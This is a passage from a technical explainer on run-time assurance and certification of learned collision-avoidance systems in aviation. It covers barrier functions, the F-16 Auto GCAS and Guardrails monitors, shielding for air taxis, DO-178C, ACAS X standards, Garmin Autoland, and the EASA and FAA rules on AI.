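Engineers can also use *run-time assurance*, in which a trusted monitor checks a controller's commands throughout the flight and overrides any that would make the aircraft unsafe. The controller can be a learned policy, a planner or a human pilot. Engineers don't have to prove that every command from the controller will be safe, but they do have to show that the monitor works, and a regulator has to approve the controller and monitor together.

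### Keeping a backup available

The monitor repeats a short loop, often many times a second:

1. The controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the action would lead to.
3. It checks whether a backup manoeuvre, started from that state, would still keep the aircraft safe.
4. If so, the aircraft carries out the action. If not, it flies the backup.

Suppose two aircraft are flying level towards each other at the same height. The backup is an automatic climb that accelerates at 0.25 g to 1,500 ft/min, and the monitor requires 500 ft of vertical separation when the aircraft pass. The climb takes about 21.5 seconds to gain 500 ft. With 23 seconds left before the aircraft pass, a learned policy proposes staying level for another second. This would leave 22 seconds for the backup, so the monitor accepts the proposal. One second later the policy proposes the same thing,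 but this would leave only 21 seconds, so the monitor rejects it and starts the climb.

Checking only whether the next second is safe would not be enough. Two aircraft flying head-on at 120 knots each are still 2.6 km apart 21 seconds before they collide, so the check would pass.

If the aircraft starts with a working backup, and the monitor accepts only actions that preserve one, the aircraft always has a backup. This argument holds whatever the policy proposes and however engineers trained it, but it depends on the prediction of the intruder's path. For example, if the intruder starts climbing at 500 ft/min just as the ownship does, the aircraft pass only about 330 ft apart.

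### A barrier condition for braking

A *control barrier function*, h, measures how much margin a system has before it runs out of safe options. It is positive while the system has margin to spare and zero at the limit. The monitor allows only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin h changes, and α is a positive number that engineers choose. The margin may shrink quickly when h is large, but it cannot shrink further when h is zero because the right-hand side is then zero.

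For example, suppose a drone is flying straight towards a boundary it must not cross. At speed v and with maximum braking a, it needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. If the boundary is a distance d away, the margin is

h = d − v²/(2a)

Let u be the drone's acceleration, with negative values for braking. The margin then changes at a rate of −v(1 + u/a), and the barrier condition becomes

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

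At 20 m/s with maximum braking of 4 m/s², the drone needs 50 m to stop. The table gives the highest acceleration that the monitor allows at this speed, in m/s²:

| Distance to boundary | Margin h | Limit with α = 1 | Limit with α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 100 m | None | 0 |
| 100 m | 50 m | None | −2.0 |
| 70 m | 20 m | 0 | −3.2 |
| 60 m | 10 m | −2.0 | −3.6 |
| 50 m | 0 m | −4.0 | −4.0 |

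With α = 1, the drone can hold its speed until it is 70 m from the boundary, whereas with α = 0.2 it has to start slowing at 150 m. A larger α gives the controller more freedom but delays braking.

Both versions assume the drone can brake at 4 m/s². If it manages only 3 m/s² and starts braking 50 m from the boundary, it needs 67 m to stop and overshoots it by 17 m. A one-second delay before the brakes act adds another 20 m.

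An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so its backup must be a manoeuvre it can sustain, such as a turn or a climb. At 200 m/s and a bank angle of 60°, the radius of a level turn is about 2.4 km. A jet flying straight at a boundary must therefore begin its turn at least that far away, and earlier to allow for the time it takes to roll.

### Two monitors on the F-16

The US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) since 2014. Hitting the ground is the leading cause of F-16 deaths, according to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, and hard manoeuvres can leave a pilot disoriented or unconscious. Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain. If it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

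An F-16 diving at 30° and 385 knots loses about 760 ft before it stops descending if it takes one second to roll level and then pulls up at 5 g. Each further second in the dive adds 325 ft to the loss. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react, but an automatic recovery can wait until just before it is needed, so it interrupts fewer low passes that the pilot has under control.

Auto GCAS can rely on one manoeuvre because terrain does not move and pulling up is nearly always the right response. No single manoeuvre works so reliably against traffic, because the other aircraft may be above or may climb too. *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning* describes a learned system that Turkish Aerospace has explored for its Hürjet trainer. If a learned policy supplies the last recovery manoeuvre, engineers have to verify that policy directly, because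 there is no simpler backup.

The other F-16 monitor, Guardrails, is the safety filter that completed 14 test points on the X-62 VISTA with a human pilot at the controls. Auto GCAS takes over completely, whereas Guardrails mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180°. It predicts the backup turn from the aircraft's current state and finds the smallest safety margin h along the way. The aircraft then receives

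(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The weight λ rises from close to 0 far from any limit, where the pilot has full control, to 1 at the limit, where the backup does. The constant β sets how suddenly control passes between them. Suppose the pilot commands a roll of 10° per second towards a boundary and the backup commands 20° per second away from it. The aircraft still rolls towards the boundary at 4° per second when λ = 0.2, but rolls away at 5° per second when λ = 0.5.

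Over the five test flights, the pilot tried to break each limit. In one test, Guardrails kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 ft while the pilot tried to fly through both limits. In another, the pilot flew straight at a *geofence*, a boundary drawn on the map, and then kept trying to roll towards it. Guardrails turned the aircraft parallel to the boundary and held it there. The last tests combined a geofence, a minimum height and a limit on g-force. In one of them, the pilot repeatedly tried to break the limits over ten minutes.

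The tests also exposed some weaknesses. The measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, because Guardrails capped only the commanded g-force and the aircraft's response was more complicated than modeled. The aircraft bobbed gently near the height limits as control passed back and forth. Guardrails also began to intervene relatively far above the minimum height, and the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests.

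The safety proof treats the aircraft as a point mass flying in still air. All the limits were fixed in advance, and no other aircraft were involved. The designers suggest handling traffic by using an evasive manoeuvre as the backup, but a moving intruder would make the margin much harder to predict.

### Shielding in crowded airspace

*Shielding* removes unsafe actions from a controller's choices before it picks one. Taye, Valenti and colleagues tested a shield with up to 32 simulated air taxis in an area with a 15 km radius in *Safe and Scalable Real-Time Trajectory Planning Framework for Urban Air Mobility*. Each aircraft planned its own path without communicating with the others. At each decision, it could choose from 15 climb or descent angles, 15 bank angles and 10 speeds, for a total of 2,250 combinations. The planner solved a Markov decision process during the flight, so the results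 don't cover learned policies.

The shield depends on each intruder's *reachable set*, which is meant to contain every position the intruder could occupy over a short period. An exact calculation would be too slow with many aircraft, so the system simulates a few flights and measures how fast they spread apart. It fits a bound of this form:

distance apart at time t ≤ K × e^(ct) × distance apart at the start

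If K is 1.2, c is 0.05 per second and the intruder's starting position is uncertain by 10 m, the bound after 20 seconds is 33 m. The planner then avoids the enlarged area instead of a single predicted track. Because the system estimates K and c from samples, the bound holds with high probability but is not guaranteed.

Shielding reduced near mid-air collisions by up to 78.7% compared with the same planner without added protection, so more than a fifth remained even in the best case. Changing the planner's reward instead of removing actions reduced them by up to 85.1%, but these best-case figures don't show that changing the reward is generally better. In dense traffic, the reachable sets can overlap until the shield has no safe action left.

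Each of these monitors depends on different assumptions:

| Monitor | Backup | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Roll level and pull up | Terrain map, aircraft position, predicted recovery |
| Guardrails | Level turn through 180° | Boundary positions, simplified flight model without wind |
| Shield from Taye and colleagues | Another of the planner's actions | Exact positions of nearby aircraft, no wind, reachable sets that hold with high probability |

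### Needless and late overrides

A monitor's override may fail if it comes too late and can create a new danger if it comes too early. Suppose a policy without a monitor would cause one near mid-air collision every 10,000 flight hours, and adding a monitor prevents it. But the monitor also overrides the policy needlessly 100 times in those 10,000 hours. If 1% of the needless overrides turn the aircraft into other traffic and cause a near mid-air collision, the monitor causes as many as it prevents.

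Engineers can reduce needless overrides by shrinking the safety margin, but a smaller margin gives less protection against delays and measurement errors. The right margin depends on how well engineers know the aircraft, the sensors and the likely behaviour of intruders.

Overrides can also disrupt the policy. After a forced climb, the aircraft may be in a state that was rare in training. If the policy has a memory of earlier observations, that memory may no longer match the commands it gave. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) addresses this problem for drones. Even a policy without memory can command the same unsafe turn as soon as the monitor returns control, which starts a cycle much like livelock. Hysteresis can prevent rapid switching here too, but the aircraft then spends longer on its backup.

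### A learned policy with a planner behind it

A learned policy and a planner can work together in this arrangement. The policy responds quickly and can account for what the intruder may do next, while the planner produces complete paths that a short program can check. One possible design works like this:

1. While the aircraft flies normally, the planner searches for a safe path from the state it will be in a second or two later.
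2. The path checker tests that path, and the computer stores it if it passes.
3. The policy proposes its next command.
4. If the command leads to a state from which the stored path still works, the aircraft follows the command. Otherwise it flies the backup it stored earlier.

Because a fallback path is stored, the aircraft still has a manoeuvre if the search for a new path is slow. The monitor prevents the policy from leaving the stored path until a new one is ready.

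Boeing's avoidance system would need fewer changes because its policy already outputs a flight plan. The path checker could accept or reject the whole plan, and a planner could supply another if the checker rejected it. But the checker would have to keep checking the plan during the flight, because the policy's plan is based on the assumption that the intruder keeps flying straight.

In both designs, safety depends less on the policy than on the monitor, the sensors and the switching logic. Suppose the policy proposes something unsafe once every 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one unsafe proposal in 10,000. If these failures are independent, an unsafe command gets through once in 10 million hours. But if 1% of the unsafe proposals result from a faulty position reading that the monitor also uses, and the monitor misses all of those, an unsafe command gets through about once every 100,000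 hours, 100 times as often. In this example, giving the monitor a separate position source would improve safety more than a better policy would.

Engineers may still find the monitor easier to verify than the policy, because it can be much smaller and they can write its rules by hand. ASTM International's standard F3269 covers such designs. It lets developers put most of their assurance effort into the monitor and backup, but they have to show that these can keep the aircraft safe when the complex function fails.

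### Tracing requirements to code

Regulators usually accept airborne software developed under DO-178C, a standard that the US organisation RTCA published in 2011. The standard has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure would not affect safety. At the higher levels, developers have to link every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and link every part of the code back to a requirement.

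For example, a requirement might forbid descent advisories below 1,000 ft above the ground. The developers turn this into a more detailed requirement that blocks the advisory when measured height is below 1,000 ft. They write a line of code that implements it and test that line at 999, 1,000 and 1,001 ft. At level A, if a decision in the code combines several conditions, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own.

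Developers can apply the same process to the code that runs a neural network, but they have difficulty with the weights because they cannot trace the value of any one of an ACAS Xu network's roughly 13,000 parameters to a requirement. A few tests can run every line of the code while leaving nearly all of the network's behaviour untested.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives a similar reason for new guidance in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2026). The agency notes that developers may be unable to describe learned behaviour fully by breaking requirements down into smaller ones. The behaviour also depends on the training data and the learning process, so the evidence has to cover those too.

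A* fits DO-178C better than a learned policy does, because engineers can write a requirement for each step of its search and trace it to the code. They can test whether the program uses the required weight on collision risk, but this doesn't show that the resulting paths are acceptable in real traffic, so they also need simulation to support their choice of weights.

### How ACAS X became a standard

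The hundreds of millions of numbers in an ACAS Xu table also have no individual requirements, so the standards organisations made the tables part of the specification. RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published standards for ACAS Xa in 2018 and ACAS Xu in 2020. These standards set out the algorithms and the performance that equipment must achieve.

The ACAS X developers and the standards committees use simulations, formal analysis and flight tests to assess whether the shared tables give good advice. Each manufacturer then shows that its own equipment stores the approved numbers and uses them correctly. DO-178C suits the manufacturer's task well because the expected output for any input is known.

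A standards committee could in principle publish a frozen network in the same way. Every manufacturer would install identical weights and compare the outputs with a reference version. But the committee would first have to agree that the network was safe. With ACAS X, it could examine the transition model and penalties and recompute the table from them. A network trained by reinforcement learning has no equivalent calculation for the committee to check. A network that copies an approved table is easier to assess, because Safety Nets like those of Christensen and colleagues can match the table at every grid point.

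### An automatic landing system already in service

Garmin Autoland chooses an airport and lands the aircraft if the pilot becomes incapacitated. A passenger can start it with a button. It can also start automatically after events such as a loss of cabin pressure or a long period without pilot activity, according to a safety notice from the UK aviation regulator, the CAA. AIN (2020) reports that the system avoids terrain and bad weather on the way to the airport, brakes to a stop after landing and shuts down the engine.

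The FAA certified Garmin Autoland for the Piper M600/SLS in May 2020 (*FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Piper M600/SLS Aircraft*, Aviation Today, 2020). *FAA, EASA Certify Garmin Autoland On Daher TBM 940* (Carey) reports US and European approval for another single-engine turboprop, the Daher TBM 940.

These aircraft fall under Part 23, the ordinary US rules for small aeroplanes. Its equipment sections require systems to do their intended job and require failures with worse consequences to be rarer. A 2017 FAA policy, listed in ARSA (2018), also explains when developers of some Part 23 equipment can verify software by testing the complete system. Neither the rules nor the policy is specific to AI, and public accounts contain little detail about how the FAA applied them to Autoland. AVweb's *Garmin's Autoland* describes the approval process as challenging and suggests that the Boeing 737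 MAX accidents may have made the FAA more cautious.

Autoland shows that regulators will approve a system that chooses a destination during an emergency. It is a weaker precedent for the planners described earlier because it controls speed with an autothrottle, so it is designed for an aircraft with a working engine, and it can abandon an approach and try again. It also relies partly on other people to keep traffic clear. It broadcasts its plans by radio, and the FAA issued instructions to air traffic controllers in *Emergency Autoland System* (2020), then added them to its permanent handbook.

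### European rules in late 2026

EASA's first guidance on machine learning, issued in 2021, covered systems that assist a person's decisions (Aviation Today, 2021). EASA now classifies AI in three main levels. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems can act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems can operate with little or no human involvement in real time. An avoidance system that a remote pilot supervises and can override would probably be Level 2, and one that acts alone would be Level 3.

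EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover Levels 1 and 2, and only supervised and unsupervised learning. This scope includes a network trained to copy an ACAS X table, which is supervised learning, but excludes a policy trained by reinforcement learning, even if the two networks have the same size and structure.

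The proposal is not yet law. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. EASA had planned it for 2026 but had not published it by September.

In June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI, which extends its guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August. The paper is not binding, but developers can use it to prepare for future rules. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the paper's opening chapters, describes several ideas that matter for aircraft avoidance:

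- Developers must show that the training data or scenarios are correct, complete and representative. For reinforcement learning, this puts much of the burden on the simulator and its encounters.
- They must define the *operational design domain*, the conditions that the AI is designed to handle. This partly replaces the missing link between a requirement and each learned parameter.
- At Level 3, an independent oversight system can take the place of a watching human, a role that resembles run-time assurance.
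- If a system clearly improves overall safety, developers may be able to meet a slightly lower assurance level, but not where a failure could be catastrophic.

### Whether a conventional planner counts as AI

It is unclear whether A* and similar planners fall within the new guidance. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, places "search and optimisation methods" under logic- and knowledge-based AI, which EASA also calls symbolic AI. That description could cover A*, RRT and Monte Carlo tree search. But mefby's account of Proposed Issue 03 separates this category from traditional programs whose rules are all written by hand and fully traceable. A* partly fits both categories, since engineers write every step of the search but the program calculates the path in flight.

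EASA bases its definition of AI on the EU's AI Act, and the guidelines on that law are just as ambiguous. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) list search and optimisation among AI techniques, but also say that some systems based on classical heuristics may fall outside the definition, such as a chess program that searches possible moves. Even some uses of machine learning to speed up established optimisation methods, such as learned heuristics, may fall outside it. The guidelines are not binding and call for each system to be judged individually.

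The new guidance therefore probably does not cover TCAS, whose rules are hand-written, but it clearly covers a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Developers of a planner would need to ask EASA whether the guidance applies to it. If it does not, the planner would still have to meet the ordinary requirements for aviation software and system safety.

### Industry standards and the FAA

The industry standard for aviation machine learning was also unfinished in mid-2026. EUROCAE and SAE International, a US-based standards organisation, are writing it together as ED-324 and ARP6983. In June, ELISA's workshop slides *AI-based Tooling* (2026) gave the planned publication date as the end of 2026. Developers could use such a standard to show how they meet a regulator's requirements only once the regulator accepts it for that purpose.

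In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA distinguishes AI that developers freeze before use from AI that continues to learn in service, and favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses. The roadmap contains principles, not detailed certification requirements. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems*, a later talk by an FAA engineer (Pham, 2025), explains the technology but carries a disclaimer that it offers only an engineering perspective. A developer seeking US approval for a learned avoidance policy therefore has to agree with the FAA on what evidence would be enough for that particular system.
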